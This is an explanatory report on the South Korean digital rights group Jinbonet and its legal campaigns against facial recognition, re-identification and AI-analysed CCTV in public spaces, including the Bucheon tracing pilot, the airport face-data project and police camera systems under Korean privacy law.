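# Jinbonet's campaign against facial recognition and AI cameras in South Korean public spaces

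## Jinbonet, camera surveillance and Korean privacy law

Jinbonet, the Korean Progressive Network, is a South Korean digital rights group that campaigns against state and corporate surveillance. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, it has repeatedly campaigned against cameras in public places that use software to recognise people or track them from street to street. Jinbonet argues that these systems lack a basis in Korean law and that the state should ban the most intrusive uses. It has opposed a tracing system in the city of Bucheon, an airport face-recognition project and police camera systems, and it has asked for stricter limits than those in the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law.

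### The organisation

Young activists founded Jinbonet in 1998. Yeo-kyeong Chang, who runs a partner organisation, gives the background in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview from June 2026. In 1990 Seok-yang Yoon, a private in the Defense Security Command, released files on floppy disks showing that the military was spying on civilians. The affair led to the first Korean lawsuit over the privacy of personal data, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised that citizens have rights over such data. Jinbonet's founders wanted to use computer networks to link Korean civil society with movements abroad, and to scrutinise how others used the technology.

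Jinbonet still both provides internet services and campaigns. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that Jinbonet joined in 2001, describes it as a provider of web hosting, email, blogs and mailing lists to hundreds of civic groups and trade unions. A later APC profile also describes its campaigns on the resident registration system, CCTV, biometric databases and location tracking. Oh Byoung-il, a founding member, has worked there full-time since 1998 and has been president since 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Byoung-il Oh*. In 2015 Jinbonet and other groups helped set up the Institute for Digital Rights, which Chang directs and which focuses on research, policy and public education.

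The group now calls itself the Digital Justice Network. It appears to have changed its name in 2025, since the logo file on its website has that year in its file name and is stored in a folder for October 2025. The new name heads the site's notice of a civil society forum on AI, *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* ("Stop the runaway AI") (min, 2026).

### The cameras

The usual official figure for public CCTV comes from the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the privacy regulator, which counted 1,607,388 cameras in 2022, up from 1,336,654 in 2020, according to the business daily Asia Economy. About half were for crime prevention (816,333), and most of the rest were for facility safety and fire prevention (698,987). The count covers only cameras that public institutions operate. Nobody has a reliable number for dashboard cameras or for cameras in shops and private apartment blocks.

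Financial News' *Korean-style surveillance society?* (2025) used Interior Ministry data to report 384,152 cameras, but it counted only those that local governments, one part of the public sector, newly installed between 2019 and 2024. This figure therefore cannot be compared with the PIPC's total of existing cameras or added to it. The newspaper's figure for 2024 alone, 65,296 installations, suggests that the total has grown well past its 2022 level.

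There is serious evidence that cameras reduce theft and robbery. Asia Economy cites a 2019 paper from the Police University's research institute that found 1.23 fewer thefts for each camera added in Seoul's Gwanak district. An earlier comparison involving part of Gangnam found that robbery fell by 65% where cameras were installed and by less nearby. Neither finding shows what recognition software would add. In a survey of 1,000 adults reported by the same newspaper, 72.5% said that cameras hardly change their behaviour, but only 49.1% trusted operators to manage the footage safely and properly. Residents who object to a particular camera rarely succeed. Financial News counted 10,873 complaints about installations in 2024, only two of which ended with a halt to the work.

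The software is changing fastest. In July 2026 the science ministry announced that it would spend 11.68 billion won on fitting about 18,100 public cameras with Korean-made neural processing units, chips that run AI models, as 박 (2026) reported in *공공 CCTV 1만 8100대에 국산 NPU 탑재된다*. That equals about one for every ninety cameras the PIPC counted in 2022. The chips supply computing power, but a camera fitted with one can recognize faces only if the operator runs software that does so.

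### From footage to a name

"Intelligent CCTV" is the general term for camera systems that use software to analyse their footage. The simplest software detects objects and events without needing to identify anyone. A neural network, trained on labelled pictures, draws a box around each object in the frame and gives it a class such as "person" or "car". The system then applies simple rules to the boxes. It reports a possible fall if a person's box drops to the ground and stays there, or an intrusion if the box crosses a line around a railway track.

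To follow a person within one camera's view, the software links the boxes around them from frame to frame by position and movement. To find the person again on another camera, it converts the picture inside the box into a list of numbers that summarises their appearance, including the colours of their clothes, their build and any bag. Some systems also include how the person walks. The software produces the same kind of list for everyone who passes the next camera and treats a close enough match as the same person, a process engineers call re-identification. A change of coat can defeat matching that relies on clothing. When re-identification works, it produces a record of where the person went and when. If the route ends at a particular front door, an operator may be able to work out the person's name without seeing their face.

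Face recognition software first finds a face in the picture and adjusts it to a standard size and angle. A neural network then turns the face into a template, usually a few hundred numbers. The network is trained to produce more similar templates for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, the software computes a similarity score from their templates and reports a match if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Raising the threshold reduces false matches with strangers but makes the system miss more of the people it should find.

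One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored record to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as a passport gate does with the passport photograph. One-to-many matching compares a face with a whole database, or with everyone on camera, to find out who or where somebody is. Remote biometric identification is one-to-many matching done at a distance, usually without people taking part. It works in "real time" if the search runs as people pass.

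The difference matters for accuracy as well as for privacy. Take an invented example. Suppose that software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, which sounds superb. A city installs it at a station that 100,000 people pass through each day and searches for 1,000 wanted people. Every passer-by now goes through 1,000 comparisons, so the chance of a false match for each innocent person is

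1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Over the day that makes about 100 false alerts. If ten wanted people really do pass through and the system catches nine of them, some 92% of its alerts point at the wrong person. Used at a passport gate, the same software would make one comparison per traveller, and even if all 100,000 were carrying a stranger's passport it would wrongly accept one of them about every ten days. (The arithmetic treats errors as independent. Real errors bunch together, for instance in bad light or among people who look alike.)

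A stolen template also does lasting damage because people can't replace their biometric features as they would a password. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Protection of Biometric Information against Facial Recognition Technology*, point out that these features are unique and stay the same for life, which makes them good for checking identity but leaves people with little remedy after a leak.

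### The privacy rules

The Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), which dates from 2011, governs camera surveillance unless another statute provides otherwise. The *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023) defines personal information to include pictures that identify a living individual, and information that can easily be combined with other data to identify one, given the time, cost and technology needed. A record of someone's route through a city, traced by their clothing, could well meet the second test. "Processing" includes generating, connecting and searching data as well as collecting it, so making a template from existing footage is itself processing. Under the general principles in Article 3, a controller (the body that handles the data) must state its purposes, collect only the minimum data they require and use the data only for those purposes.

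Article 15 lists the grounds on which a controller may collect and use personal information. Consent is one, but two others are more important for public bodies. They may collect and use information when another law specifically provides for it, or when they unavoidably need it for a task that statutes assign to them. Other grounds cover contracts, imminent danger to life or property, and a controller's legitimate interests where these clearly outweigh the individual's rights.

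That list mostly does not apply to footage from public cameras. Article 25 allows fixed cameras in open places only for certain purposes, chiefly crime prevention and investigation, facility safety, fire prevention, traffic enforcement and traffic information, or where a statute specifically allows them. Since 2023 it has also permitted some filming that stores no footage, for example to count visitors. The operator must put up a sign, and a public body must first consult residents and experts. The operator may not record sound, turn the camera on other places, or handle it arbitrarily for a purpose other than the original one. Article 58 exempts footage from a lawful public camera from Article 15 and from the individual's right to demand that processing stop. A separate article covers mobile cameras, which the *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* lists as wearable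 devices, hand-held devices and those on vehicles or drones.

Article 25 covers installing and aiming cameras but has no specific rules on analysing the footage, and much of the legal argument comes from that gap. An operator can argue that a camera installed against crime still serves the same purpose when software searches its footage for a suspect. A critic can respond that turning every passing face into a template is a new and far more intrusive kind of processing, which nobody authorised by allowing the camera. The text of Article 25 does not settle the matter, so the answer depends mostly on two other articles, from which public cameras are not exempt.

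The first is Article 18, which bars a controller from using personal information beyond the purpose of collection or sharing it beyond the permitted scope. The exceptions include fresh consent, a special provision in another law and, for public bodies, criminal investigation and prosecution. A public body may also use information for another purpose if it could not otherwise perform a duty under another law, but only after the PIPC has deliberated and agreed. Most exceptions do not apply if the new use would unfairly harm the person concerned.

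Article 23 gives extra protection to sensitive information, such as health data and political opinions. The Enforcement Decree extends the category to data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, if the data was produced by technical means to identify a particular individual. A face template made for matching fits that description, and so would a gait profile used in the same way. Ordinary photographs fall outside it and, on the natural reading, so do records of clothing. This is one reason a system that tracks people by their jackets is easier to defend in law than one that uses faces. To process sensitive information, a controller needs the person's separate consent or a statute that requires or permits the processing. Nobody can collect separate consent from a crowd in a street, so public face recognition needs such a statute.

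Two features of the rule weaken it. The Korean word used for "statutes" covers government decrees as well as Acts of the National Assembly, so the executive may be able to grant itself permission. Kim and colleagues want the article to accept only Acts. The decree also stops treating biometric data as sensitive when a public body processes it under certain exceptions in Article 18, including the one for criminal investigation. The strongest protection in PIPA can therefore cease to apply to the police in the situations where they would most want to use the technology.

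The public-health rule has changed since the pandemic. In 2020–2022 the *Personal Information Protection Act* exempted the temporary processing of personal information from Chapters III to VII where public safety or public health urgently required it. Those chapters contain all the articles on purpose, sensitive data and cameras described above, as well as the individual's rights of access and erasure. The general principles of Article 3 still applied, as did a duty to process the minimum data for the minimum time and keep it safe. Officials who relied on the exemption therefore had considerable discretion, although they still had to show that the processing was urgent and temporary.

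The 2023 amendment, in force since September of that year, deleted this exemption. Urgent need for public safety or public health is now one of the ordinary grounds in Articles 15 and 18. The Act's other safeguards apply to such processing, including Article 23, which has no emergency exception. A city that wanted to use facial recognition with its cameras in a new epidemic would need a statute permitting it to process biometric data.

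### The regulator and the Human Rights Commission

The PIPC enforces the Act. It can demand documents, carry out inspections, order a violator to stop, impose fines and surcharges, and refer a case for prosecution. Its camera cases can be routine. In 2021, it issued corrective measures to 23 businesses over CCTV rules and fined nine of them a total of 17 million won, as Koo reported in *CCTV Recording Notice Board Must Be Installed or Fines May Be Imposed*.

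The PIPC has less power over the bodies that run most public surveillance. Under Article 64, it can recommend corrective measures to central government agencies and local governments but cannot order them. Agencies should respect these recommendations unless they have a special reason not to, and the PIPC can still fine them for some breaches. The commission sits under the Prime Minister, though the Act requires it to work independently. Of its nine members, the Prime Minister proposes the chair and vice chair, the chair proposes two more, the president's party recommends two, and the other parties recommend the remaining three.

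Recent reform has concentrated on companies and data leaks. The amendment that took effect on 11 September 2026 mainly introduced punitive fines, a stronger role for privacy officers and an improved certification scheme (Financial News, 2026). The maximum surcharge rises to 10% of revenue for the most serious cases, such as repeated violations or leaks affecting more than ten million people. These changes do not alter the rules for public cameras, but a wider review may. The PIPC (2026) set up a task force on the whole privacy framework on 30 July 2026 and opened a public consultation a week later.

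The National Human Rights Commission of Korea is an independent state body that judges conduct against constitutional and international human rights, so it can object to a system that complies with PIPA. It investigates complaints against public bodies, opens its own inquiries, gives opinions on bills and policies, and may submit views to the courts. It cannot order a ministry to shut down a system. An agency that receives one of its recommendations must report within 90 days how it will respond, and give reasons if it refuses. The commission may publish the exchange.

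## City systems introduced during the pandemic

South Korean contact tracers were already using card payments, phone locations and CCTV footage when Bucheon, a city of more than 800,000 people on the edge of Seoul, proposed to automate part of the work. In late 2020 the city bid for national funding for a pilot that would find COVID-19 patients in footage from its public cameras, and it later planned to start the pilot in January 2022. Jinbonet does not appear to have published a separate statement on the project, so the objections to it come from other people. Jinbonet's dispute was with Seongdong, a Seoul district that put face-recognising temperature cameras at bus shelters.

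### Bucheon's tracing system

The most detailed account comes from the 110-page business plan that the city sent to the science ministry. Park Dae-chul, an opposition lawmaker, gave the plan to Reuters, whose article Inquirer Technology republished in the Philippines as *South Korea to test AI-powered facial recognition to track COVID-19 cases* (2021). Tracers would start with an infected person, presumably with a photograph, and face recognition software would track that person through footage from more than 10,820 cameras. The tracers would get a list of the patient's movements and close contacts, and learn whether the patient had worn a mask. The city wanted about ten staff at one public health centre to use the system.

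The software would recognise gait as well as faces, according to Biometric Update's *South Korean face biometrics data-sharing scandal gets worse*, which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Hankyoreh. Recognising gait would help while masks covered half of most faces.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a research organisation, pointed out that the city's assurances left open what the software would compare faces with. If it had only the patient's picture, contacts would appear as unknown figures, and staff would still have to identify them from card or phone records. With a database of residents' photographs, the software could identify the contacts itself, and anyone else too.

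The science ministry contributed 1.6 billion won and the city 500 million, a total of about 194,000 won per camera. The cost was this low only because the cameras were already in place. *When Officials Share Personal Data*, another summary of the Hankyoreh investigation, notes that Bucheon had installed them to fight crime.

According to the plan, the system could track up to ten people at once in five to ten minutes, while a human tracer needed 30 minutes to an hour for one person. These figures would make the software about sixty times faster, but they were forecasts in a funding bid. The city was also inconsistent about how long manual tracing took. Its mayor, Jang Deog-cheon, wrote on Twitter that analysing a single piece of footage sometimes took hours. The comparison also seems to omit the time staff would need to check the matches, and an unchecked false match could add a stranger's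 movements to a patient's record.

### The city's defence and its critics

Investigators often worked 24-hour shifts and relied heavily on what patients told them, which was not always true. They could use footage to check those accounts. A city official told the Korea Times, in a report excerpted by the blog ROK Drop, that the pilot would "drastically reduce the time and resources" that tracing required. According to the same report, civic groups feared for the privacy of infected people.

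The city relied on the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, lawmakers had loosened privacy rules so that health authorities could obtain personal data during an epidemic without a court's approval. The national disease control agency said that face recognition was lawful as long as it stayed within the Act. But the power to obtain CCTV footage does not obviously include the power to turn the faces in it into templates. PIPA's public-health exemption, then still in force, might have allowed this, but it would have been awkward to call the pilot urgent when its planned launch came more than a year after the bid.

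The official also told Reuters that there was no privacy problem, because the system would put a mosaic over the face of anyone who was not a subject. Masking limits what staff can see, but it does much less to limit the processing, because the software has to examine a face before it can determine that the face belongs to someone else.

Patients had to consent before the city could use face recognition on them. If they refused, the official said, the system could still track them by their silhouette and clothes. The consent rule did not cover patients' contacts or passers-by.

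Rights advocates and some lawmakers worried that the government would keep and use the data long after the pandemic. Park, the opposition lawmaker who had released the plan, called it "a neo-totalitarian idea" and objected to monitoring people without their consent. The official answered that tracers followed the disease control law, so there was no risk of a leak. Inquirer Technology's report of that answer included no date for deleting the data. The science ministry said only that it had no current plans to extend the project nationwide.

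The worry about later uses had some basis. According to Biometric Update, an unnamed official told the Hankyoreh that the system might serve other purposes. The project already reused cameras bought for another purpose. Biometric Update also reports that developers were training the recognition software on data collected from the public without notice or consent. If so, the intrusion began before the system was used to trace patients. This allegation deserves some caution because the site's summary seems to be wrong about another city in the same story.

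Sources disagree about the system planned in Ansan, also in Gyeonggi Province. Biometric Update reports that the city planned the same tracing system as Bucheon. *When Officials Share Personal Data*, which draws on the same Hankyoreh investigation, instead describes a system to alert police to emotional expressions that might signal child abuse. Kim and colleagues support the second account, describing a 2021 plan for AI cameras in childcare centres that would look for suspicious behaviour or negative emotions towards a child. Parents and activists objected that developers would need children's faces to train the software. Some parents also doubted that a camera could recognise abuse from behaviour and expressions. The city council eventually cut the project's entire budget.

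### Whether Bucheon switched it on

It is not publicly established whether Bucheon ever used face recognition on patients, switched to tracking by clothing alone, or dropped the system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 276* describes the system as deployed and gives the date as 1 January 2022. However, the entry's only source is a Reuters article from December 2021, published before the planned start, so it cannot show that the system ran.

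The PIPC does not appear to have ruled on the project. It reviewed the handling of pandemic data more generally and approved the results in November 2021, as Koo reported in *PIPC*. That was before the project's planned start, so the review could not have covered the system in operation. It is not known what happened to any footage, templates or movement records that the pilot produced.

### The Seongdong bus shelters

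Seongdong's cameras did go into use. In August 2020 the district introduced ten bus shelters, at more than $80,000 each, with air sterilisers and an automatic door that kept out anyone whose temperature was too high. IPVM's *South Korea Bus Outdoor Temperature Screening Endangers Public* identified the camera outside the door as a tablet that its maker sold for face recognition as well as for temperature checks. (IPVM is a trade publication that tests surveillance equipment.)

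Jinbonet had already complained to the district about the same type of tablet at the entrances to the district office and a public library. The district replied that PIPA did not regulate the system because Article 58 exempted information processed temporarily to meet an urgent public-health need. According to Jinbonet, the district's reply and the vendor's manual showed that the tablet could identify people, although the district was not using a face database at the time.

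Jinbonet told IPVM that the shelter was "highly likely to violate the PIPA" and called the district's reasoning "ridiculous". It denied that the situation met the exemption's requirement of urgency. It said the PIPC had already decided that even firefighters handling personal information in emergency rescues during the pandemic needed some other legal ground. Jinbonet also cited Interior Ministry guidelines that limited the exemption to temporary processing when the normal rules were difficult to follow. It said Seongdong's system had no other rules or safeguards to replace the normal ones.

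Jinbonet argued that if PIPA did apply, the district needed separate consent to record people's temperatures and to make face templates, since both were sensitive information. The amendment that classified biometric data as sensitive took effect on 5 August 2020, just as the shelters were opening.

Kwang Bae Park, a partner at the law firm Lee & Ko, took the opposite view. Park told IPVM that temperature checks had become common practice since the outbreak, and that the usual consent requirements did not apply to temporary data processing urgently needed for public health. Park said checks at the entrance to a building or shop would meet that condition "in most cases".

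The two sides were partly talking about different things, since the lawyer's statement covers temperature checks but not face templates, where Jinbonet's case is strongest. That part of Jinbonet's case depends on whether the tablets made templates at all, which remained unsettled. A device that finds a forehead, measures its temperature and discards the picture has not produced biometric data to identify anyone, although the temperature reading may still be health data.

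IPVM's technical criticism supports an argument Jinbonet did not make, that a district can hardly claim an urgent need for a fever check that doesn't reliably detect fever. IPVM had tested eight temperature tablets and found consistent problems even in controlled indoor conditions, and international standards call for indoor screening. At the shelters, people approached the camera outdoors in face masks, or with umbrellas and long fringes in the way.

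Other districts used the face recognition openly. Dongjak, also in Seoul, put similar cameras in all its neighbourhood community centres, where they recognised faces automatically and saved entry records for contact tracing, as Jong-il Park reported in *Dongjak-gu Installs Facial Recognition Temperature Measurement Cameras in All Dong Community Centers*.

Jinbonet complained about the tablets to the PIPC and the Human Rights Commission. Both were considering the complaint in August 2020, and neither seems to have published a result. The question is now mostly historical because the 2023 amendment deleted the exemption Seongdong relied on.

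### Intelligent CCTV since the pandemic

Cities have since been adopting selective monitoring, a type of intelligent CCTV in which software analyses every camera feed and shows operators only those where something seems to be happening. A large part of its appeal is that it needs fewer operators. *지능형 선별 관제 시스템* (2023), published on the government portal Smart City Korea, recommends 50 cameras per operator. Seoul planned to convert about 160,000 cameras to intelligent CCTV by 2026. At the recommended load, watching all of them without the software would take 3,200 operators on every shift.

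The English version of the same guide, Smart City Korea's *AI-based Selective Monitoring System*, lists falls, fights, arson and intrusion among the events offered for detection. It also lists "wandering", which it illustrates as one to three people walking around a particular space, as many people do while waiting for a friend.

The portal's guide advertises detection up to 600 times faster than by eye, but this figure probably describes searches of recordings, not the speed of live alerts. The guide says the software searches an hour of stored video in six seconds, which is exactly 600 times faster than watching it. It gives accuracy rates of 99.2% for people and 98.5% for number plates, but no error rate for fights, falls or wandering.

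In 2024, Bucheon also promoted AI-based selective monitoring and spent more than 1.7 billion won on adding and replacing security cameras, some of them on hiking trails and walking paths, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Smart City' Bucheon... Strengthening Safety Network with Intelligent CCTV and Crowd Safety*. The city runs software that measures crowd density at events such as its azalea festival and warns the relevant agencies. The software is meant to prevent another disaster like the Itaewon crowd crush in Seoul.

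Several of the objections to the tracing system are much weaker for software that flags a fall without making a template to identify anyone. Such software does not process the kind of biometric data that needs separate consent. It cannot match a passer-by to the wrong name, though its alerts can still send a guard or a police officer to someone who has done nothing. The objection about purpose is also weaker, because looking for fights is close to what the city installed its crime-prevention cameras to do.

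Jinbonet also criticises public-sector AI more broadly. In February 2025, it and the Institute for Digital Rights published *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee et al., 2025), which found no official data on which AI systems public bodies use, even though researchers had counted 3,870 AI contracts in the decade to 2022. Jinbonet suggests a public register of each system's purpose, functions and developer, because residents cannot opt out of public services the way they can avoid a company's product. Secrecy is a problem even when the software does not identify anyone. Bucheon has passed a basic AI ordinance, but the report finds that such local ordinances tend to lack specific rules.

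They also argue that a system may need a new legal basis if it does more than make existing work more efficient and significantly affects people's rights. By that test, a city could plausibly defend software that only chooses which feed an operator sees, but it would find software that reconstructs a person's route much harder to defend.

The objections about retention and training data still apply. Footage of someone falling remains personal information if the person is recognisable, and developers need recordings of pedestrians to train the software to recognise fights and collapses. One park system detected risky behaviour, with no stated aim of identifying visitors, but still needed an exception from existing rules. Smart City Korea's *Park safety operation system using artificial intelligence technology* (2022) records that the approval required the operator to delete faces and vehicle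 numbers promptly or de-identify them.

Later reuse is the most serious remaining concern, because the portal's guide to selective monitoring also lists functions for following people across several cameras and tracing their paths. A city that buys the package to detect falls may already have much of what Bucheon wanted for tracing. The guide also lists face blurring, so the risk depends largely on which functions a city turns on and who checks their use.

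Some programmes do identify people. In 2022 a company installed a trial system at an Incheon subway station to recognise and track suspects in real time, adapted from technology for finding missing people, according to Smart City Korea's *Zebra & Sequence installed 'Face Recognition System' at Incheon National University Station* (2022). In January 2023 the Human Rights Commission urged the prime minister to halt real-time remote face recognition in public places until a law regulated it, according to The Korea Times (2023). Four months later, Smart City Korea's *IFEZ, next year's goal of completion IFEZ Smart City base service phase* (2023) promoted a "face recognition video control service" in the Incheon Free Economic Zone with a fictional story about a parent whose two children had not come home from school.

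## Airport and police systems and the dispute over their legal basis

Jinbonet's fullest legal argument is about a national border project. In April 2019 the Justice Ministry and the science ministry agreed to develop software that would recognise travellers at airport immigration and follow them through the hall. Private companies trained the software on about 170 million records that the Justice Ministry had collected from people entering and leaving the country. The government mentioned the project in a press release that June but did not explain how it would gather the data or who would develop the system, and those details came out only in October 2021.

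### The airport project

Automated gates at Korean airports already used one-to-one matching, but the new system would identify people without a passport scan. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021) describes a one-to-many search of the ministry's database for faces filmed in the immigration area. The software would also flag unusual behaviour. The article drew on ministry documents obtained by the lawmaker Park Joo-min.

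According to Chang and colleagues, the ministry began with 320 million records and kept those with usable photographs. That left 57.6 million records of Koreans and 120 million of foreigners, so the commonly cited figure of 170 million is slightly low. The companies received the photographs and also passport numbers, nationalities, birth years and genders. Some records dated from 2005.

These figures count records, not people. *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) refers to more than 170 million individuals, but the Korean records alone outnumber the country's population. Hankyoreh reported that in 2018 the ministry held over 200 million photographs of about 90 million foreigners. It also reported that the Korean photographs came from people who had signed up for the automated gates, because the Immigration Act did not let the ministry collect facial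 images from other Korean travellers.

Chang and colleagues count twelve companies that trained their software in a government laboratory, while Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* counts 24. The companies had no clear contracts, and the government planned to pick the best performers later.

Helping the industry was an open aim of the project. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which ran it for the science ministry, valued the Justice Ministry's facial data at 500 billion to 1 trillion won. It noted that companies would otherwise have to get each person's consent and pay 20,000 to 100,000 won per person. NIPA expected the technology to spread to banking and shopping, and to searches for missing children and illegal immigrants.

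The ministry also wanted footage of people moving through Incheon International Airport. In 2020 it installed 88 cameras around immigration, 50 of them fixed face-recognition cameras, and it planned to use 400 by the end of 2022. It removed the cameras soon after the project became public.

The justice minister promised to look into possible misuse, according to Hankyoreh's *'I first learned of it today'* (2021). Asked about commercial use by the developer, the ministry said it planned to restrict use of the data. Jinbonet and four other groups demanded an immediate halt. In a joint statement, quoted in a Vice report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, they called the system illegal and a significant violation of international human rights norms. Lawmaker Park Joo-min thought the system might help with immigration checks and airport security, but wanted its legality re-examined.

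### The argument over the Immigration Act

The Immigration Act lets officials use biometric information for entry and departure inspections. Chang and colleagues read this as allowing only one-to-one matching, but the companies were training software for one-to-many tracking. The ministry had not asked for consent to process face templates, so under PIPA it needed a statute that allowed this, which in Jinbonet's view it did not have.

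The weakest part of this argument is the claim that "inspection" means one-to-one matching, which is not in the provisions the ministry cited. An officer who checks an arriving passenger against a list of wanted people is making a one-to-many search, and most people would call that an entry inspection. Jinbonet's simpler point, that training a company's software is not inspecting anybody, is stronger.

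The ministry told Park Joo-min's office that it had taken advice from a law firm. It argued that it had collected the photographs to confirm travellers' identities and was now using them to develop better ways of doing so. It could also cite a rule in PIPA that allows uses reasonably related to the original purpose without fresh consent. But that rule covers personal information in general, and sensitive information must meet a separate test.

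The PIPC investigated from December 2021 to April 2022 and largely sided with the ministry. According to Lee and colleagues, the commission accepted that the templates were sensitive information, but found that the Immigration Act's provisions on collecting biometric data were a sufficient basis for processing them. It also found that training fell within the original purpose, because the Act's purpose is safe border control and it allows machines to carry out inspections. The commission fined the ministry 1 million won (about $700) for failing to properly disclose that it had outsourced the processing, the only breach it punished.

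The PIPC also had to decide whether the companies were contractors working for the ministry or outsiders receiving data for their own ends, because PIPA has different rules for the two. Under a Supreme Court ruling, a company counts as an outsider if it has its own interest in the data beyond its fee. The PIPC found that the companies had no such interest.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the project's design. In January 2022 Chang, speaking for the Institute for Digital Rights, said that more than ten companies had used the data to improve their own products and that many had obtained patents, as 손 reported in the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. Even a company that lost the competition for the contract would have improved its product. NIPA had cited such benefits to industry as a reason for the project. In the ministry's favour, the companies worked in a laboratory set up by the government,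 and who supervises the processing is also a factor in the Supreme Court's test.

Lee and colleagues support much of Jinbonet's conclusion with a different argument. The Korean constitution allows the state to restrict people's rights only by law, and they argue that more severe restrictions require more specific laws. By that standard, a broad clause about border inspections is a poor basis for processing faces on this scale. Their argument does not rely on the difference between one-to-one and one-to-many matching.

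They also point out that PIPA does not define how explicit another statute must be to count as permitting the use of sensitive information. This gap makes the PIPC's reading easier to defend as an interpretation of PIPA, but leaves open whether such a loose standard is constitutional.

The PIPC came closer to Jinbonet's position on the airport cameras. According to Chang and colleagues, it said that crime prevention and facility safety could justify installing and operating CCTV, but that using it to recognise faces or movements required separate legal grounds. It did not rule on whether the airport cameras were lawful, because the ministry had suspended the project before using the footage. The principle matters beyond the airport because it means that permission to install a camera does not include permission to identify the people it films.

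### The destroyed data and the constitutional complaint

With help from civil society groups, about twenty Koreans and foreigners asked the ministry whether it had used their data. The ministry refused to check, saying it could not identify individuals from facial data alone. This was an odd answer because the project was meant to identify people by their faces and, according to Chang and colleagues, the companies had also received passport numbers.

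The applicants turned to the Personal Information Dispute Mediation Committee, which dismissed their request because the ministry had already destroyed the training data and closed the laboratory. The ministry destroyed the data in March 2022, while the PIPC was still investigating. Deleting the face data protected travellers from some later misuse, but it also prevented them from finding out whether they had been affected. The deletion also would not remove what the companies' software had already learned. Chang and colleagues say the intended use of those algorithms remains unclear.

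Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights and two other groups had meanwhile asked the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, to examine the project. The board closed the case for lack of sufficient grounds.

According to Asia Business Daily, the applicants filed two complaints with the Constitutional Court between December 2021 and July 2022, arguing that the project violated their dignity, privacy and right to control their personal information. On 26 February 2026 the court unanimously dismissed the case without ruling on the merits. It found that the applicants had no remaining interest to protect because the project had ended and the data no longer existed. It also saw no concrete risk of repetition, because the justice minister had said there were no plans to resume the project or start a similar one.

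The PIPC's decision therefore still stands, and the Constitutional Court has not said whether the Immigration Act was a sufficient basis. The outcome also shows how hard it is to challenge a secret project this way. The applicants could not sue before they knew about the project, and the court considered the matter closed once publicity had helped to stop it.

In August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) describes as a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest. When the bill passed its committee in May, the law firm Shin & Kim explained why the industry wanted it. Companies could already reuse anonymised or pseudonymised data, but they complained that images, video and voice recordings processed this way often did not train AI well enough.

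The amendment gives Jinbonet's earlier argument some support, because agencies would have had less need for a new exception if they could already reuse photographs freely for training. But the amendment may also make a similar project easier to defend in future. If the exception extends to sensitive information, a ministry would no longer have to rely on a general clause about border inspections.

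### The police camera project

The police have been developing a system with similar functions for use on the streets. In 2017 the National Police Agency and the science ministry announced plans for intelligent CCTV that would identify missing children and suspects. The police's first five-year technology plan, for 2019–2023, added the aims of tracking criminals by face recognition and predicting crimes and dangerous behaviour from camera footage.

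Chang and colleagues put the project's budget at 32.5 billion won. The science ministry was responsible for the core recognition software, the industry ministry for wearable devices that verify identity, and the police for applying the technology and building the infrastructure. The system identifies and tracks people remotely, in real time, by their faces and behaviour. It completed its trial in November 2023 at the control centre in Anyang, Gyeonggi Province.

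The police then budgeted another 750 million won, starting in 2024, to improve the technology and link it to their national system. That is about 2% of the original cost. It is too little to buy a new national camera network, but it might pay for much of the work of connecting the software to cameras that cities already own.

The second plan, for 2024–2028, goes further. The police want to recognise and match many people across several video feeds at once, and to detect abnormal behaviour and voices through patrol cars, drones and robots as well as CCTV. Other software would analyse the behaviour of stalkers and sex offenders and estimate how dangerous each person is. All this would feed into a Korean version of a real-time crime centre, a control room that combines live information from several agencies to direct the police response. The centre would also use open-source intelligence, maps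 and simulations of the risks from protests and crowds. The plan also includes drones to record assemblies and demonstrations.

The police justify faster detection partly by citing a recent increase in random attacks on strangers. Jinbonet accepts that scientific crime prevention and accurate evidence could make the public safer, and Lee and colleagues consider face recognition especially useful for finding missing children and older people. To find a missing child, the software needs a photograph and must scan everyone who passes. Face recognition does little against a random attacker whom the police are not already looking for, so their argument about random attacks depends on detecting behaviour instead. Results from Anyang would help in judging the system, but Chang and colleagues do not report how many people it found or how often it picked out the wrong person.

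### Research powers and police powers

The police base their technology projects on Article 33 of the Act on the Organization and Operation of National Police and Autonomous Police, which requires the head of the police agency to promote research, experiments and technology development for public security, and to train specialists. Chang and colleagues argue that this covers research and development only. Using a finished system on the public would require authority under the laws on police work and under PIPA. They say it is unclear whether the police secure that authority as a project moves from prototype to pilot to regular use.

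Jinbonet is right about the wording of Article 33, but the police have other laws to draw on. Some scholars argue that the broad definition of police duties in the Act on the Performance of Duties by Police Officers can authorise new methods of preventing danger, because lawmakers cannot anticipate every technology. PIPA's exceptions for criminal investigation also give the police more freedom than other agencies.

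Lee and colleagues consider the definition of police duties too vague a legal basis for face recognition. They argue that once the police are investigating a suspect, using face recognition without the suspect's consent is a compulsory measure, so the rules on warrants apply and unlawfully obtained evidence could be inadmissible. For preventive policing, they would accept a general clause where people cooperate voluntarily, but not where the police process the faces of people who have no choice. They find no Korean law that specifically authorises face recognition in policing.

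### Pooled data and the German ruling

Jinbonet also objects to police plans for the information they already hold. By 2024 the police's shared data platform linked 297 types of data, 125 from within the agency and 172 from outside. The police plan to merge more than 100 information systems, buy further data and train their own AI models on the combined data. They say they will use only data that the law allows, and only for limited purposes such as public safety and crime prevention. Chang and colleagues reply that such purposes are too vague to limit much. They point out that police files include political views and membership of unions and parties, as well as criminal records.

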